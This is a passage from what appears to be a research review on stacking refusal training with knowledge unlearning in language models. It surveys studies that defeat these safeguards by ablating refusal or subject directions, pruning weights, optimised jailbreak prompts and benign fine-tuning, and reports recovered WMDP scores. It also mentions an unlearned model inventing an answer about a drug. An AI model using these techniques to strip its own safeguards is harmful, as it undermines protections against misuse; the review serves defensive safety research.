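The evidence from Qwen is weaker. The instruction had a similar effect, but the similarity to the refusal direction was close to zero in both formats, and there were only 67 refused questions to compare. Ablating the corresponding heads did not bring refusals back. The competing-heads explanation therefore rests on one model of modest size, but the near absence of refusals in multiple-choice form is well supported. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) also found almost no refusals in larger models. gpt-oss-120b refused 0.6% of the biology questions and 1.7% of the chemistry questions, and the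 other models refused none.

Suppose a developer gives a model both defences, and each either holds or fails. With invented but realistic numbers, the results might be:

| Unlearning | General refusal training | WMDP score | Correct answers to open-ended hazardous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Holds | 27% | Almost none |
| Holds | Fails | 27% | Almost none |
| Fails | Holds | 65% | Few |
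| Fails | Fails | 65% | Many |

The WMDP score shows whether unlearning has held, but refusal training barely affects it. A model that scores 65% may have lost both defences, or it may have lost only unlearning and still refuse nearly every dangerous request. In the formula for joint failure, the score is therefore evidence about p2, the probability that unlearning fails, but provides almost no evidence about p1 or the correlation. Refusal training targeted at one subject is an exception, because it can also lower the score.

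Some developers already interpret the test this way. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats accuracy on the chemistry questions as a measure of the model's knowledge, not of the strength of its safeguards. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) go further by measuring the two separately. They score WMDP by taking the most likely of the four letters as the model's answer, even if the model would otherwise refuse. They then measure how often it complies with openly dangerous requests and multiply the two rates, so a model with 60% accuracy that complies with 5% of requests scores 3%.

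Multiplying the two numbers gives a better summary than either alone, but it assumes that a model is as likely to know the answer when it complies as when it refuses. Epifantsev and colleagues found no significant correlation between refusing the open-ended version of a question and picking the right letter, so the assumption is reasonable for ordinary chat models. They did not test unlearned models, where the same attack might weaken both defences. To find out whether the combined defences resist attack, a researcher has to attack the finished model with open-ended questions and record, for each attempt, whether it refused and whether its answer was correct.

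## Whether the two defences share internal representations

Unlearning could lower a model's WMDP score by triggering something like a refusal inside the model. If so, anyone who stopped the model from refusing would also get the knowledge back, and a developer who used both defences would in effect have only one. A 2026 study posted on the forum LessWrong tested this on six unlearned models.

### Stopping refusals in unlearned models

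All six models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other groups had trained to unlearn hazardous biology, each with a different method. The methods included RMU, NPO, and a variant of each designed to withstand later fine-tuning (ILU-RMU and NPO-ILU). GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on a retain set. IDK-AP trains the model to answer "I don't know" to questions about the forgotten subject. The original model scored 73.2% on the WMDP biology questions and refused 98% of a standard set of harmful requests.

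The test was to find each version's refusal direction, ablate it and see whether the WMDP score rose. This is informative only if the ablation stops refusals, so the author first checked that it did, using harmful requests not used to find the direction. Only ILU-RMU passed this check. Ablation cut its refusals from 98% to 0%, but its WMDP score stayed near 34%. The 95% confidence interval excluded a gain of more than 1.4 points, although unlearning had lowered the score by about 39 points. Ablating random directions, or a control direction found by the same procedure, made no difference either.

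This result is informative because two other tests showed that much of the knowledge was still there to recover. The first repeated Arditi and Chughtai's test of RMU, which ablates a direction tied to the forgotten subject instead of to refusal. This raised ILU-RMU's score from 34.3% to 57.9%, closing 61% of the gap to the original model. The second fine-tuned the model on harmless data unrelated to biology, which raised the score to 57.8%. General knowledge did not improve in either test, so a general repair of the model is unlikely to explain the gains. ILU-RMU was therefore suppressing knowledge without relying on the refusal direction.

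The other five versions did not allow such a clean comparison.

| Version | Ablating the refusal direction | WMDP score when the subject direction is ablated | WMDP score after unrelated fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILU-RMU | Refusals stopped, no knowledge returned | 34.3% to 57.9% | 34.0% to 57.8% |
| RMU | Refusals only partly reduced | 28.0% to 53.9% | 28.1% to 69.5% |
| NPO | Text too incoherent to judge | 26.6% to 56.4% | 26.8% to 49.3% |
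| NPO-ILU | Text too incoherent to judge | No confirmed gain | 27.2% to 44.3% |
| GradDiff | Text too incoherent to judge | No confirmed gain | 26.4% to 54.1% |
| IDK-AP | No refusals left to remove | 34.9% to 42.1% | 35.2% to 40.4% |

Some of these gains are misleading. GradDiff's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 24.9% to 54.7% during the fine-tuning, so the training probably repaired a badly damaged model. The two NPO versions wrote incoherent text, so any gain in their scores is hard to interpret. RMU is the clearest case of recovery through fine-tuning because it regained nearly all of its lost WMDP score while its MMLU score fell slightly.

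Even in the better cases, a correct letter did not always reflect knowledge. The author asked the RMU and ILU-RMU models to explain a sample of the answers that changed after the subject direction was ablated, and judged only 40% of RMU's explanations and 47% of ILU-RMU's to be sound. The rest contradicted the chosen answer, failed to support it or made no sense. But only 60% to 63% of explanations were sound even for answers that were correct both before and after the ablation, so unlearning had probably damaged the models' ability to explain their answers. If just under half of ILU-RMU's gain is genuine, ablating the subject direction closed about 30% of the gap rather than 61%, which is still far more than ablating the refusal direction did.

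### What the test leaves open

The main result comes from one version of one fairly small model, scored on multiple-choice questions. In ordinary chat models, ablating the refusal direction barely affects which letter the model picks. The test therefore shows that ILU-RMU's low score does not depend on the refusal direction, but the model could still rely on refusal when it has to write out an answer.

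Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) provide some of the missing evidence in *Unlearners Can Lie*. They asked models open-ended questions about hazardous biology and counted how often each declined to answer or said it did not know. The original model did so for 1.9% of questions and the version treated with RMU for 1.4%. RMU therefore doesn't seem to work by making the model refuse, even when the question format allows it. The unlearned model may instead invent an answer, as in one example where it made up a description of a painkiller that had been withdrawn because of its risks to the heart.

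Another limitation is that refusal has more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* uses ablation to test whether a direction is relevant to refusal, and does not treat the result as proof that refusal works through it. In ILU-RMU, the ablation stopped every refusal in the test, so a second refusal mechanism would have to be one that the test requests don't trigger. This is possible, but there is no particular reason to expect it.

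The LessWrong study also did not measure whether ILU-RMU still refused harmful requests after the subject direction was removed. It showed only that removing refusal does not restore the knowledge, whereas Wollschläger and colleagues count two directions as independent only if ablating either one leaves the other unchanged. The missing measurement matters more to a developer, because an attacker who wants the knowledge would start by removing the subject direction.

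### Unlearning towards refusal

Some methods create an overlap on purpose. Gu and colleagues wanted unlearned models to admit that they could not answer, so they trained an RMU model further, replacing RMU's random target with a refusal direction derived from questions the model already declined. The share of hazardous questions that the model declined rose from 1.4% to 60.9%, and it declined 45.4% both at first and when asked again. Training the RMU model to say "I don't know" instead produced a similar initial rate, 63.4%, but that model declined only 26.2% both times.

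They also tested IDK-AP, which uses the "I don't know" training without RMU. The model often declined open-ended questions but still did well on the multiple-choice versions, which suggests that the training taught it to decline without removing the knowledge. IDK-AP is refusal training aimed at one subject, although researchers list it among unlearning methods.

Shen and colleagues took a similar approach with LUNAR, which moves the activations for forgotten material into a region where the model declines to answer. In tests on common knowledge, the model forgot the chosen facts equally well whether the target was refusals of harmful requests or replies about imaginary things. The developer can therefore partly choose how much such a method overlaps with the model's safety refusals. The overlap may be a weakness, since *Red Teaming LLM Unlearning* reports that removing a refusal-like direction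 from a model treated with LUNAR restored some forgotten facts about invented contracts. The paper does not show that this was the model's general refusal direction.

In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) replaced RMU's random target vector with directions that represent properties such as truthfulness, positive sentiment and refusal. They either added the direction to the activations or trained the model to remove it, and studied how this affected the rest of the model's behaviour.

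The earlier two-dimensional example shows the difference. Suppose a hazardous sentence has the activation (10, 5) and the refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8), so its refusal reading is 10. Moving 20 units along the direction gives a target of (22, 21), with a reading of 30. Removing the component along the direction gives a target of (4, −3), with a reading of zero. Both targets require the model to represent the sentence differently, which may be enough to disrupt its access to knowledge of the subject.

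Both versions lowered the WMDP score, but they had opposite effects on refusal. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B, with WMDP scores averaged over biology and cybersecurity.

| Change to activations on hazardous text | Refusals of harmless requests | Refusals of harmful requests | WMDP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.8% | 98.1% | 58.7% |
| Random direction added | 4.8% | Not reported | 34.0% |
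| Refusal direction added | 100% | Not reported | 31.8% |
| Random direction removed | Not reported | 98.1% | 57.5% |
| Refusal direction removed | Not reported | 1.9% | 38.4% |

This is good evidence that a low WMDP score does not depend on refusal. The score fell to about the same level in a model that refused every harmless request and in one that refused almost no harmful requests. However, the latter model's MMLU score also fell, from 63.8% to 55.1%, so general damage may explain part of its lower WMDP score. The effects on refusal were weaker in Zephyr-7B. Adding the refusal direction raised refusals of harmless requests from 8.6% to 37.5%, and removing it lowered refusals of harmful requests from 90.3% to 49.0%.

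The changes in refusal also spread well beyond the forget set. Training redirected only activations on hazardous biology and cybersecurity, yet the model began to refuse everyday requests, or stopped refusing harmful requests of all kinds. One likely reason is that the retain set consisted of encyclopaedia text, which had no examples of requests and how to respond to them.

These results don't mean that ordinary RMU interferes with refusal in the same way, because its random vector is unlikely to line up with the refusal direction. Dang and colleagues prove that in a space of d dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and any fixed one is at most ε in size, with a probability of at least

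1 − 2e^(−(d−1)ε²/2)

provided ε isn't too small. Llama-3-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so the similarity is below 0.05 in at least 98.8% of cases. As Wollschläger and colleagues showed, though, directions at right angles can still affect each other in later layers. The better evidence is therefore that adding a random direction barely changed refusals in practice. But that test counted refusals of harmless requests, and a model could go on answering those normally while it lost its refusals of harmful ones.

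Dang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may only mask the hazardous knowledge, but their experiments show that the same kind of unlearning can make a model refuse too often or hardly ever. A developer therefore can't assume that refusal training will remain intact after unlearning.

### Refusals lost during training

In the LessWrong study, some models refused less even though nobody had trained them to stop refusing. The original Llama refused 98% of the harmful requests, but the IDK-AP version refused none of them, even before any ablation. RMU also reduced refusals, while ILU-RMU kept them at 98%. The IDK-AP result is surprising because IDK-AP trains the model to decline questions. It seems that a model can learn to say "I don't know" about biology while losing its refusals of other harmful requests.

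A shared direction is only one possible explanation for such a loss. Two defences share a direction if erasing it disables both. They can also use the same layers but different directions, since a layer can contain thousands of them. Or they may share nothing in the finished model, but training one may have damaged weights that the other needed. Only a shared direction would let an attacker disable both defences by erasing a single direction, but damage during training is just as serious for a developer because it can remove a defence before anyone attacks.

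Damage during training seems the most likely explanation for IDK-AP, because ordinary fine-tuning is known to weaken refusals. *RefusalGuard* (2026) considers three ways fine-tuning could do this. In the two-dimensional example, a harmful request at (10, 5) has a refusal reading of 10. Fine-tuning might move its activation to (10, −5), which lowers the reading to 2. It might instead leave the activation unchanged but rotate the direction that controls refusal from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, −0.6), which lowers the reading to 5. Finally, the new task might require changes along the refusal direction itself, so that the model can't learn the task fully without disturbing refusal.

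There is evidence for the second of these changes. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) found that the refusal direction drifts while a model learns to follow ordinary instructions, and that holding it in place during training reduces the loss of safety. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) instead argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the model's output that turns internal signals into refusals, and that this also explains why refusals can be recovered. If so, further training can suppress refusals without removing the signals that produced them, much as unlearning can suppress knowledge without removing it.

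These three papers don't study unlearning, but unlearning is also further training on a limited set of examples, so it could have the same effects. It may be more disruptive, because it is designed to push the model away from its earlier behaviour. The LessWrong study did not establish which change had occurred in IDK-AP. That version scored only 47.3% on MMLU, compared with 65.3% for ILU-RMU, so the loss of refusals may have been part of broader damage to the model.

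Finding that refusal training and unlearning change the same weights would be little evidence that they share a mechanism. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) compared the main directions in which different kinds of further training move a model's weights. Training on useful material overlapped more with safety training than training on harmful material did. If overlap indicated a shared mechanism, we would expect harmful training to overlap more, since it is what undoes safety. The paper concludes that these directions belong to a general "learning subspace", a set of directions in which the weights move whatever the model is learning. Refusal training and unlearning could therefore both move the weights in these directions and still work quite differently.

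### Recognising harmful material

Even if refusal and unlearning act through different directions, they could still depend on the same signal to recognise what to block. An early result on unlearning harmful answers shows that such a signal can be broad.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, trained two small chat models to unlearn harmful answers to 100 requests, then attacked them with 100 different requests. For comparison, they trained another version of each model only on harmless conversations. With handwritten jailbreaks on the new requests, this version of Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers 67.8% of the time, compared with 54.3% for a version that had only learned to refuse the first 100 requests and 0.8% for the unlearned version. They called the spread of unlearning to untrained subjects the "ripple effect".

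Different jailbreaks produced very different activations in the models for the same request, which helps to explain why refusal training generalised poorly. But the activations for harmful answers clustered together even when the answers were about different subjects, so pushing the model away from some of them also pushed it away from others.

The method behind the 0.8% figure also trained the model to refuse, which makes it hard to credit unlearning alone. The unlearned Llama model also refused 29.6% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, compared with 4.0% for the version trained only on harmless conversations. But when Zhang and colleagues used RMU without any examples of refusals, the rate of harmful answers to the new requests still fell to 0.5%, so refusal training is not necessary for the ripple effect.

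Zhang and colleagues took the effect as a sign that the models had lost harmful knowledge they were never trained to forget, because the models now gave a very low probability to harmful answers on the new subjects. But later recovery experiments have shown that knowledge can remain in a model that gives a low probability to answers containing it. The treated Llama model also gave useful answers to 97% of harmless questions about related subjects, so much of the surrounding knowledge was intact. A simpler explanation is that the model learned to recognise harmful answers in general and avoid producing them. This would make unlearning resemble refusal training, except that the model would respond to the answer instead of the request.

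The difference could still be useful, as in circuit breaking, because a jailbreak that disguises the request may not change the answer much. But the ripple effect was weaker for harm that is spread thinly or depends on context, such as persuasive misinformation. Hazardous biology poses a similar problem when a dangerous answer consists mostly of facts that are harmless on their own, because neither defence can reliably detect such an answer from its parts.

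In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) found that reducing a model's refusals in one subject also reduced them in others, and more so where the model represented the subjects similarly. They studied only two subjects in two small models, so the link with similarity is tentative. Developers still have reason to check refusals well outside the subject they have changed, because a test limited to biology, for example, could miss a loss of refusals about cybersecurity.

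### Separate mechanisms and premise 4

The two defences are mechanistically independent if someone can disable either one without affecting the other. For RMU and its close variants, the evidence favours separate mechanisms. Removing refusal from an ILU-RMU model did not restore its hazardous knowledge, models treated with RMU rarely refuse, and similar methods can lower WMDP scores while refusals rise, fall or barely change. I give the ILU-RMU test the most weight because it is the only one that removed refusal after unlearning was complete and also showed that there was knowledge to recover.

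The evidence for independence in ILU-RMU is only half complete, because nobody has shown that the model still refuses after the subject direction is removed. There is no usable evidence either way for NPO, because the NPO models wrote text too incoherent to test. LUNAR and other methods that steer towards refusal make the two defences overlap by design, so independence would be surprising.

Premise 4 of the case for using both defences is that the model will still refuse after an attacker restores the knowledge. Separate mechanisms make this possible, but only if the model keeps its refusals through unlearning. The IDK-AP version did not keep them, so the premise fails for it even before an attack. A developer can detect this by remeasuring refusals after unlearning, and may be able to prevent it by including refusals in the retain set, as Zou and colleagues did for circuit breaking.

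Whether refusals stay intact depends on how the attacker recovers the knowledge. They are most likely to survive if the attacker holds the weights and ablates only the subject direction, since in RMU-style models that direction probably has little to do with refusal. But the same attacker could also ablate the refusal direction, so the remaining refusals would add little work. Refusals are much less likely to survive fine-tuning. Harmless training restored much of ILU-RMU's score and is also known to weaken refusals, so one round of it could undo both defences even though they work through different directions.

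## What published attacks recovered from refusing and unlearned models

If refusal training and unlearning suppress knowledge in much the same way, the same kinds of attack should recover it from models trained with either. Łucki and colleagues tested this in 2024 and published their paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. They concluded that unlearning is not really different from safety training, and their results partly support this. If they are right, a developer would have less reason to expect one defence to hold when the other fails.

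### Three defences on one model

Łucki and colleagues compared three protected versions of Zephyr-7B. The first was the RMU model that Li and colleagues had released. Łucki's team trained the other two, one with NPO and a retain term, and the other with DPO, where refusals were the preferred replies to questions on the hazardous subjects.

The researchers assumed full access to the weights. They considered unlearning to have failed if any attack recovered a significant part of the lost score, either without changing the weights or by fine-tuning on data that contained almost nothing about the hazardous subject. They counted the letter with the highest probability as the model's answer, so a model that would otherwise have refused still got a score.

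The published attacks fall into five classes: reading inner layers, optimised prompts, pruning, ablating directions and fine-tuning. Reading inner layers means converting the activations partway through the model into word probabilities, as if they came from the last layer. An optimised prompt is text found by a computer search, and pruning deletes a small share of the weights.

| WMDP biology score | RMU | NPO | Targeted DPO |
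|---|---|---|---|
| Before protection | 64.4% | 64.4% | 64.4% |
| After protection, no attack | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Reading inner layers | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Optimised prompt | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pruning | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Ablating directions | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |

The scores in the fine-tuning row come from training on a few texts in the forget set, so the models may have relearned some of the knowledge. But training on a small amount of text from outside the forget set had a similar effect, raising the scores to 61.6% for RMU, 52.7% for NPO and 57.0% for DPO. Training on more of this text returned all three models to their original level.

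Łucki and colleagues summed this up as "Existing unlearning methods are not different from safety training". They point to four similarities between the defences. All of them depend on particular directions in the activations and wear off quickly when the model trains on unrelated text. Between 0.9% and 2.4% of the weights account for much of each defence's effect. For each model, a single string of text can weaken the protection on many questions.

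RMU was the best defence against reading answers from the model's inner layers, where its score stayed close to chance. The DPO model scored much higher on the same test (48.2% in the paper's table, 56% in its text). This fits how the two methods train models. RMU scrambles the activations on hazardous text, so the right answer may never form, whereas a model trained to refuse can compute the answer without outputting it.

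NPO resisted the other four attacks best. Ablating directions recovered all of the score that RMU had removed, about 62% of what DPO had removed and about 45% of what NPO had removed. Łucki and colleagues took this as a sign that NPO unlearns more deeply. NPO also damaged general knowledge more than RMU did, but that damage alone doesn't explain its resistance. Targeted DPO lowered the MMLU score further, to 49.7% compared with NPO's 52.1%, yet more of the hazardous knowledge could be recovered from it.

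Two results weaken the evidence for that resistance. Ablation cut the NPO model's MMLU score by another 6.5 points, so the attack may have recovered less partly because it damaged the model. Enough unrelated text also still restored the NPO model completely.

The results for optimised prompts are the hardest to interpret. Feng and colleagues showed that these prompts can raise a score even in a model that has never been through unlearning. Łucki and colleagues found that some prompts let the RMU model hold a conversation again, but its answers about hazardous subjects were often wrong and overconfident. They also found that the prompts that raised its test score the most did not always restore its ability to converse.

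### How far the comparison goes

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports the conclusion as a claim about safety fine-tuning in general. The experiment supports something narrower.

Each of the three models had only one defence, so the study compares the defences but does not test them in combination. It shows that the same classes of attack work on both kinds. But the researchers fitted the attacks to each model separately, and a string or direction that defeats one defence may do nothing to the other, so an attacker facing both might still have to defeat each one separately. Of the three quantities that Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish, the study comes closest to measuring the first, co-vulnerability. However, it gives only average scores, so we can't tell whether the attacks recovered answers to the same questions from the RMU and DPO models.

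The refusal baseline was also unusual because it learned to refuse questions on the test's subjects rather than harmful requests in general. General refusal training barely affects WMDP scores. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an ordinary refusal-trained chat model, scored about 70% in biology without any attack. An attack therefore has nothing to recover from that model on this test. The results show that unlearning resembles targeted refusal training. Comparing unlearning with general refusal training would require open-ended questions that the model refuses.

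NPO is DPO without the preferred replies, so some resemblance in how the two behaved is unsurprising. RMU works differently, so its resemblance to targeted refusal is more informative. RMU was also the easiest of the three to undo under most attacks.

None of this supports premise 1, that unlearning removes the knowledge. It remains unclear whether getting past refusal also gets an attacker partway past unlearning, and the study has no model on which to test that.

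### Attackers who can only send prompts

Most people who try to misuse a commercial model can't read its activations or prune its weights. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested what such people could do with simple changes to the prompt. They covered eight unlearning methods and three model families, and assumed that the attacker could see the model's output and next-word probabilities.

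The RMU model's biology score stayed near 30% under every alteration of the questions tested, compared with 66.5% for the original Zephyr-7B. The model unlearned with Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) also started at about 30%, but one kind of altered prompt raised its score to 57.3%. Classifiers trained on the models' activations extracted nothing useful from the RMU model, but could identify the right answers in the ELM model once the prompt had changed.

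The RMU and ELM models both scored about 30%, but they behaved quite differently. Only about 40% of the RMU model's replies were valid answers, but about 40% of those were correct, which is noticeably better than chance (25%). Jang and colleagues gave the invalid replies the score for guessing, so the model's overall score was 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 25% = 31%. About 90% of the ELM model's replies were valid, and it was right about 30% of the time.

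The prompt study by Jang and colleagues shows that RMU can resist people who try simple rewordings, which is a real benefit for a provider that keeps its weights private. It also shows that unlearning methods with the same initial score can differ a great deal in how easily a prompt gets past them. Four of the other methods also resisted the rewordings, but those models had lost general ability, so their low scores may partly reflect damage. Jang and colleagues overstate RMU's result when they call it robust removal of knowledge, because an optimised prompt found by Łucki and colleagues raised RMU's score to 53.9%, and ablation restored it fully.

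### Attackers who can change the model

Che and colleagues ran prompt attacks and attacks on the model itself against the same set of models, so their results can be compared directly across levels of access. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight versions of each during training. Adding one model released by others brought the total to 65 unlearned models. Five of their 11 attacks worked through the prompt, and six altered the activations or weights.

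The table shows biology scores for five of the methods. Each row uses the version that best combined a low WMDP score with general ability. TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance) is meant to withstand later changes to the weights.

| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best attack on the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
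| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| GradDiff | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

The three methods left out of the table ended at 64% or 65% under the best attack on the model itself. TAR seems to be the exception, but it had badly damaged the model, which scored 0.12 out of 1 on a test of longer written answers, compared with 0.78 for the original model. Che and colleagues therefore regard TAR's resistance as unremarkable.

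As the last two columns show, attacks that altered the model recovered far more than prompts did. Against circuit breaking, which had the best overall balance of forgetting and general ability, prompts recovered two points and altering the model recovered 40. Fine-tuning accounted for most of the recovery, and very brief training was enough. Some of that training used biology papers, so the last column mixes recovery with relearning. But the speed of the return suggests that most of the knowledge was still in the model, as do other results from fine-tuning on harmless data. Yoon and colleagues use the term "benign relearning" for the return of forgotten content after fine-tuning on harmless data that does not contain it. Ideally, this would not happen in a model retrained without that content.

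A developer who keeps the weights private can still use fine-tuning attacks to get a cautious estimate of what prompts might one day extract. For 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best of the five prompt attacks. The UK AI Security Institute then tried its own prompt attack, which most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. These results come from one family of models, so the pattern is not guaranteed to hold.

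### Whether the attacks exploit the same weaknesses

Che and colleagues also looked at whether the 11 attacks succeed against the same models. Their results can be arranged in a table with a row for each model and a column for each attack, where each cell holds the rise in that model's score. If all the attacks exploited a single weakness to different degrees, one number per model, its fragility, would be enough to reconstruct the table, whereas 11 unrelated weaknesses would require 11 numbers per model. Principal component analysis finds the smallest set of such numbers that reproduces most of the variation.

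Che and colleagues found that three components, or three numbers per model, explained 89% of the variation among the 65 unlearned models. They take this as a sign that different attacks exploit related mechanisms. Some of the groupings support this. For example, fine-tuning on harmless text and pruning tended to succeed on the same unlearned models as some of the prompt attacks, which work in a completely different way. In the same analysis of nine versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using attacks meant to make them comply with harmful requests, three components explained 96% of the variation.

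The percentages are less striking than they look. With 11 attacks, the three largest components must explain at least 3/11 of the variation, or 27%, even if the attacks have nothing in common. Attacks with more varied results also count for more, because the paper describes centring the scores but not putting them on a common scale. The first component mainly separated two fine-tuning attacks from the others. Those two produced some of the largest gains, so much of the 89% may reflect only them.

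Nine models are too few to support much of a conclusion. Nine centred rows can have at most eight components, so the top three must explain at least 37.5% of the variance, and with so few models, chance patterns will usually push that figure much higher. A single unusual model can also dominate the result, and one of the nine had been trained to comply with harmful requests, while the other eight had extra training to refuse. Che and colleagues say that with nine samples they found no clear evidence of a reliable correlation between prompt attacks and attacks on the model itself.

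Even taken at face value, the two figures don't measure whether an attempt that gets past refusal also gets past unlearning. One analysis measures attack success on unlearned models by multiple-choice score, and the other measures it on refusing models by how far they comply. Each suggests that a model weak against one attack tends to be weak against certain others. Nothing in the method shows that the three components in one analysis correspond to the three in the other.

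All 65 unlearned models were made from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had general refusal training, so they may well have had both defences. But a multiple-choice test measures very little of the effect of refusal. Asking the same models open-ended questions before and after each attack could have shown how often the two defences failed together.

### Newer unlearning methods

The older methods have done no better in later tests. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each protected by one of nine methods, including RMU, NPO, ELM, TAR and circuit breaking. The biology scores started between 20% and 34%, and all nine ended above 60%. The training data concerned the hazardous subject, so the models were relearning it, and the results don't prove that the knowledge was still there.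 They do show that none of the nine methods would stop someone who has the weights and suitable data.

Rosati and colleagues also proved a limit on defences that aim to make harmful fine-tuning very slow. For a broad class of these defences, an attacker who knows enough can restore the normal speed with effort that grows only in proportion to the size of the model. The result doesn't cover methods that work in other ways, such as by removing knowledge.

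An unlearning method may seem to resist fine-tuning only because it barely changed the model or badly damaged it. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) applied 12 methods to Llama-3.1-8B and ran the same relearning attack on 11 of the resulting models. RMU had lowered the average score on biology and cybersecurity from 57% to about 29%, and the attack raised it by 27 points, back to roughly where it began. Six other models regained almost nothing. Unlearning had barely changed three of them, so they had nothing to regain, and had damaged the other three so badly that their general accuracy was close to chance. A low score after an attack therefore counts in a method's favour only if the score was also low before the attack and the model still works.

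Some methods from 2026 do seem to meet that standard. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, propose an explanation of why the older ones fail. A model's activations on hazardous text vary a lot along a few dominant directions and only slightly along thousands of minor ones. The dominant directions mostly represent things that many texts share. Ordinary unlearning makes most of its changes there, and those are also the changes that further training reverses most quickly. In a simplified mathematical model, the share of the change along a direction that an attack reverses is roughly

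1 − e^(−c·σ²·T)

where σ² is how much the activations vary along that direction, T is the length of the attack and c is a constant. Suppose c·σ²·T is 3 for a dominant direction, so that the attack reverses 95% of the change. For a minor direction with a hundredth of the variance, the exponent is 0.03 and the attack reverses only 3%.

Xiao and colleagues therefore removed the dominant directions from the quantity that unlearning trains on, which forces unlearning to act on the minor ones. They evaluated this on Llama-3.1-8B with Deeb and Roger's test, in which the attacker retrains the model on some of the forgotten facts and then checks the others. In biology, retraining raised accuracy from 26.7% to 49.8% with standard RMU and from 22.8% to 26.4% with the best new combination. That combination scored 64.5% on MMLU, compared with 65.1% for the original model. In cybersecurity, accuracy rose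 from 28.7% to 54.6% with RMU and from 25.9% to 31.6% with the new combination. The approach also helped in two other models of similar size.

These results are much better than anything the older methods achieved without badly damaging the model, but it is less clear what they show about removal. In the formula, a minor direction recovers slowly, but it does recover if the attack continues long enough. Xiao and colleagues also argue that an attacker can't reliably rebuild the minor directions even with unlimited training, but this argument relies on the same simplified account. They did not test jailbreaks.

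Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, reached a similar diagnosis. They measured how much of each change to Llama-3.1-8B's weights fell within the 50 most dominant directions. The share was 34% for a fine-tuning attacker and between 33% and 41% for four older unlearning methods, which suggests that these methods make their changes in the same directions where an attacker will undo them. The share was about 6% for RepSelect, which filters out the dominant directions before each update.

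RepSelect, an unlearning method, was tested on five datasets and three models, one of them with 15.7 billion weights. In all 15 combinations of dataset and model, the probability of the unwanted answers after a fine-tuning attack remained lower than with any of five older methods. On hazardous biology in the Llama model, the attack raised that probability from 0.017 to 0.033. RepSelect also withstood prompts that contained examples of correct answers. MMLU scores stayed within about two points of the original.

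RepSelect's advantage over the older methods, a 4 to 40 times larger drop in that probability, depends partly on how Sondej and colleagues set up the comparison. They stopped every method as soon as it had disturbed the model's ordinary behaviour by a small fixed amount. RMU and NPO had barely begun to unlearn biology by then, so an attack had little forgetting to undo. The rule is fair for a developer who won't accept side effects, but it makes the comparison less informative about how well the older methods resist attacks at full strength. The biology results also come from only 95 test questions.

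RepSelect has not been tested against jailbreaks either. Sondej and colleagues argue that jailbreaks do not apply because jailbreaks target refusal training, which their models don't use. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier evidence, since Łucki and colleagues weakened both RMU and NPO with prompts found by an automated search that was originally a jailbreak method. A prompt can get past unlearning if the knowledge is still in the model, whether or not the model has learned to refuse.

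Two other papers report similar gains. In *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026), an extra training stage after RMU reduced the recovery of WMDP knowledge in a 3-billion-parameter model under both harmful and harmless fine-tuning. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that knowledge unlearned with a method called JensUn++ did not return when the model was trained further on the retain set.

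All of these favourable results come from the methods' own developers. That matters because RMU also withstood its developers' jailbreak search, then failed a few months later against attacks that other researchers designed around how it works. Sondej and colleagues did design an attack using knowledge of their own defence, and it recovered less than ordinary fine-tuning did. This is encouraging, but it may only mean that they didn't find the right attack.

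### Larger models

Most of this evidence comes from models with 3 to 9 billion weights, far smaller than the leading commercial models. The few results on larger models suggest that unlearning is harder to apply to them, though this difficulty may not be permanent.

*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) used RMU to remove cybersecurity knowledge from two models, then fine-tuned each on data it was supposed to retain. In Zephyr-7B, RMU lowered the score from 44.6% to 27.0%, and fine-tuning raised it back to 42.4%. In the larger Qwen2.5-14B, RMU lowered the score less, from 58.3% to 47.9%, and fine-tuning raised it to 55.2%, recovering about 70% of the loss.

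Ataee and Triantafillou had even less success with Qwen3-32B. Its biology score started at 81.5%, and ten of the 12 methods left it at about 83%. Another lowered it to 74.5%, and the last reduced it to chance but also destroyed the model's general knowledge. The training was probably too weak for this model, since even gradient ascent, which had wrecked all three smaller models, did nothing to it. Stronger training might have lowered the score, but we can't tell from these experiments how much it would have damaged the rest of the model, or how much of the knowledge an attacker would then have recovered.

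## What stacking the two defences buys

Adding unlearning to refusal training usually puts a second barrier in front of the same knowledge. How much it helps depends on what attackers can access.

### Attackers who can only send prompts

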